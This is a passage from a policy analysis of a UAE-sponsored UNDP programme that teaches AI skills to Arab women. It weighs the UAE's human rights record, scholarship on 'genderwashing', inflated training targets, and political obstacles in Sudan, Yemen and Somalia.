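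The UAE also gives UNDP publicity and access to ministers, and the two have worked together for a long time. Their Future Skills Academy grew out of the Knowledge Project, a much older partnership between UNDP and a foundation named after Dubai's ruler. When it announced the academy in 2024, UNDP said that only 1.7 per cent of people in the region counted as "digital talents" and listed gender inequality among the problems it would address. *Empowering women in the Arab States region* describes UNDP's separate academy for women leaders. The new initiative combines UNDP's interests in digital skills and women's advancement.

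UNDP risks becoming reluctant to criticise a sponsor. In 2002 its first *Arab Human Development Report* said the region lacked freedom, women's empowerment and knowledge. The initiative addresses women's empowerment and knowledge, but UNDP would find it hard to raise the lack of freedom at a forum in Dubai. However, UN agencies depend on the consent of governments everywhere, and UNDP would face a milder version of this problem with almost any sponsor in the region.

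### What do critics say about the UAE?

No critic seems to have addressed the initiative directly yet. It was launched only two weeks ago, and the coverage that names it just reports the launch. The objections below are about the UAE's record or about similar programmes.

Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International have criticised the UAE for years over its treatment of women and dissidents. Unlike an Emirati man, an Emirati woman married to a foreigner does not automatically pass her nationality to her children. An Emirati woman normally needs a male guardian to conclude her marriage contract, although a court can step in if he refuses without good reason.

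The limits on speech are more severe. Ahmed Mansoor, an engineer and human rights activist, has been in prison since 2017. A court sentenced him to ten years in 2018 over his social media posts, and he received a further sentence in 2024 at a mass trial of dissidents. In 2016, researchers found that someone had tried to take over his phone with commercial spyware.

A determined critic would say that this undermines the initiative's main promise. The partners promise women a say in AI policy, but the sponsor imprisons people for criticising its own policies. A specialist who learned that the police were using her employer's software to track activists would take a serious risk by saying so in public. SAFE-T has a similar weakness. At its launch, Sheikha Fatima rightly argued that online threats and blackmail make women less able to express themselves, but fear of arrest has the same effect.

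Supporters can point to real reforms. Since 2020 the UAE has required private employers to pay men and women equally for the same work, and has abolished lighter sentences for so-called honour crimes. Women outnumber men among Emirati university graduates. Nine days before the initiative became news, Haifa Al Kaylani, who founded the Arab International Women's Forum, praised the country's leadership and called for closer links between universities and industry (Al Nowais, 2026, *UAE leads the way in empowering Arab women, says international advocate*). Such links would suit this programme well.

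Some official claims need qualifying. The federal statistics centre says that the constitution guarantees men and women equal rights (FCSC, 2025), but the constitution's main article on equality, which rules out distinctions of race, nationality, belief and social status, does not mention sex. Women have held half the seats in the Federal National Council since 2019, but the council mainly advises the government and cannot pass laws by itself.

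The best reply may be that most trainees will never live under UAE law. A woman who takes an online course in Rabat, for example, is bound by Moroccan law. The objection is strongest for women who move to the Gulf and for the policy track, where the UAE would help advise other governments.

### Is the initiative a way to improve the UAE's image?

In *How Autocrats Weaponize Women's Rights*, the Swedish political scientists Bjarnegård and Zetterberg (2022) call this "autocratic genderwashing", which they define as taking credit for advances in equality to draw attention away from undemocratic practices, such as human rights violations. It works because many people associate women's rights with democracy. *How Authoritarians Exploit Gender* (Bjarnegård and Zetterberg, 2026) compares it with "genderbashing", in which leaders attack women's rights to win over conservatives, and argues that the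 same leader may do either, depending on the audience, because both are ways to stay in power.

Saudi Arabia is one of Bjarnegård and Zetterberg's main examples of genderwashing. The government let women drive in 2018 and, around the same time, arrested several of the women who had campaigned for it. They also observe that economic measures, such as opening the labour market to women, usually cause less controversy than changes to family law or reproductive rights, and so lend themselves to genderwashing. An AI course fits that description well, because it offends almost nobody and requires no change to guardianship or nationality law.

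There is some evidence that the practice works. Sarah Bush, Zetterberg and a colleague ran an experiment with people who work in international development. They were willing to give more aid to undemocratic governments that had advanced women's rights, and also saw those governments as more democratic, according to Democracy Paradox's *How Autocrats Instrumentalize Women’s Rights* (2023). The UAE gives aid and does not need it, so its reward would be a better reputation among people like those who work for UNDP.

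The theory does not fit this case perfectly, though. Bjarnegård and Zetterberg write mostly about reforms inside a country, and they mention the UAE only once in the 2026 essay, as fifth in the world for women's share of parliament. Motives are also hard to test under their argument, because a government that wanted only good publicity and one that sincerely wanted to help women might both launch a programme like this.

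Bjarnegård and Zetterberg accept that even superficial reforms can create openings for women, especially those with links to the government, who may turn an empty promise into something real. But in 2023 Bjarnegård and Daniela Donno wrote in *Window-dressing or window of opportunity* that researchers knew much less about whether such reforms make a difference to women than about why governments adopt them. Donno, in *Autocratic backsliding in 'gender-washing' regimes*, argues that one has to look at relations between the ruler and the women's movement. The initiative is hard to judge this way because Women in AI is only partly independent of the government.

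Women in the region may care less about this than scholars do. Brookings' *Does genderwashing taint the struggle for gender equality* describes surveys, including one in Algeria, on whether people support quotas for women in politics when the quotas also help an undemocratic government. Some respondents thought the help to the government outweighed the gains for women. Women and people who favoured equality tended to put the gains for women first. A free course requires much less of women than a quota does, so many would probably take it without worrying about who gets the credit.

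The UAE is probably sponsoring the initiative partly to improve its image, so there is reason to be sceptical of success stories that come only from the sponsors. A woman in Amman could still reasonably accept a useful course.

### Do large targets reward counting?

The Dominican pledge shows how quickly a large number can become vague. Al Bayan called it an initiative for one million AI "experts", while The National's headline was *UAE to train 1 million AI coders in Dominican Republic* (2026). Dominican Today's *The Dominican Republic signs agreements to provide training in artificial intelligence* (2026) described one million scholarships, open to the general population through a state technical institute, ITLA. Learning to write prompts does not make someone an expert or a coder, and a scholarship is only an offer of a place.

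It is also unclear whether these million people would all be new learners. ITLA was already involved in a national AI literacy programme, RD Inteligente, which had its own target of one million. That programme had registered 54,000 people 16 days after launch, according to Presidencia de la República Dominicana's *ITLA registra 54,000 participantes en programa de alfabetización en inteligencia artificial RD* (2026). If the two governments counted the same learners, each could report a million from one set of courses. The schools project has a milder form of this problem, since it promises to benefit about 60,000 people with 400 computers, or one for every 150 people.

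The worry is that a headcount target could lead the Arab women's initiative to favor the women who are easiest to reach. An employed graduate in Dubai and a displaced woman in Sudan count equally toward the total, but teaching the woman in Sudan costs far more. Officials also get most of the publicity at the launch, while poor results would emerge years later, when some of those officials will have moved to other jobs.

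Large targets can still be worth setting, because they attract partners and press and can push an organisation to find cheaper ways to teach. One Million Arab Coders produced about 100,000 finished projects, and a programme with a smaller target might have produced far fewer.

### Could politics get in the way?

The hardest objection to answer concerns Sudan, whose army has been at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. The army-led government accuses the UAE of arming the group, which the UAE denies. In January 2024 a panel of UN experts called reports of these arms supplies credible. Sudan took the UAE to the International Court of Justice in 2025, accusing it of complicity in genocide. The court dismissed the case that May because it lacked jurisdiction, and did not rule on the accusation. The next day Sudan declared the UAE an aggressor and cut diplomatic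 relations.

Sudan has roughly a tenth of the 20 countries' combined population, so it would get about 10,000 of the 100,000 places if they were divided by population. Conflict would make many of those places hard to fill. The dispute adds a separate difficulty, which would differ across the three tracks.

Online training is the least vulnerable, because a woman can enrol without her government's help. But universities and ministries might refuse to advertise a course with the UAE's name on it, and some women might not want an Emirati certificate, on principle or because it could get them into trouble. Founders would have more difficulty if they needed a visa for an investors' exhibition in Dubai. A national policy dialogue requires the government to take part, and while the quarrel lasts, Sudan's ministers are unlikely to attend one that the UAE sponsors.

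UNDP could solve much of this by running the Sudanese part under its own name. It already works in Sudan and needs good relations with the authorities for its other projects. It could also enrol Sudanese refugees in Egypt, where the dispute would matter less. The uncertainty over who leads the initiative matters here because UNDP could do all this more easily as leader than as the AI Office's partner.

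Similar problems could arise in other countries. Yemen's internationally recognised government ended its defence pact with the UAE in December 2025, and Somalia cancelled its agreements with the UAE the following month. Like Sudan, both are among the countries where women have the fewest alternatives. The AI Office could let UNDP remove the Office's name from the courses there. The Office would lose some publicity, but agreeing to this would be good evidence that it cares more about the training than about the credit.
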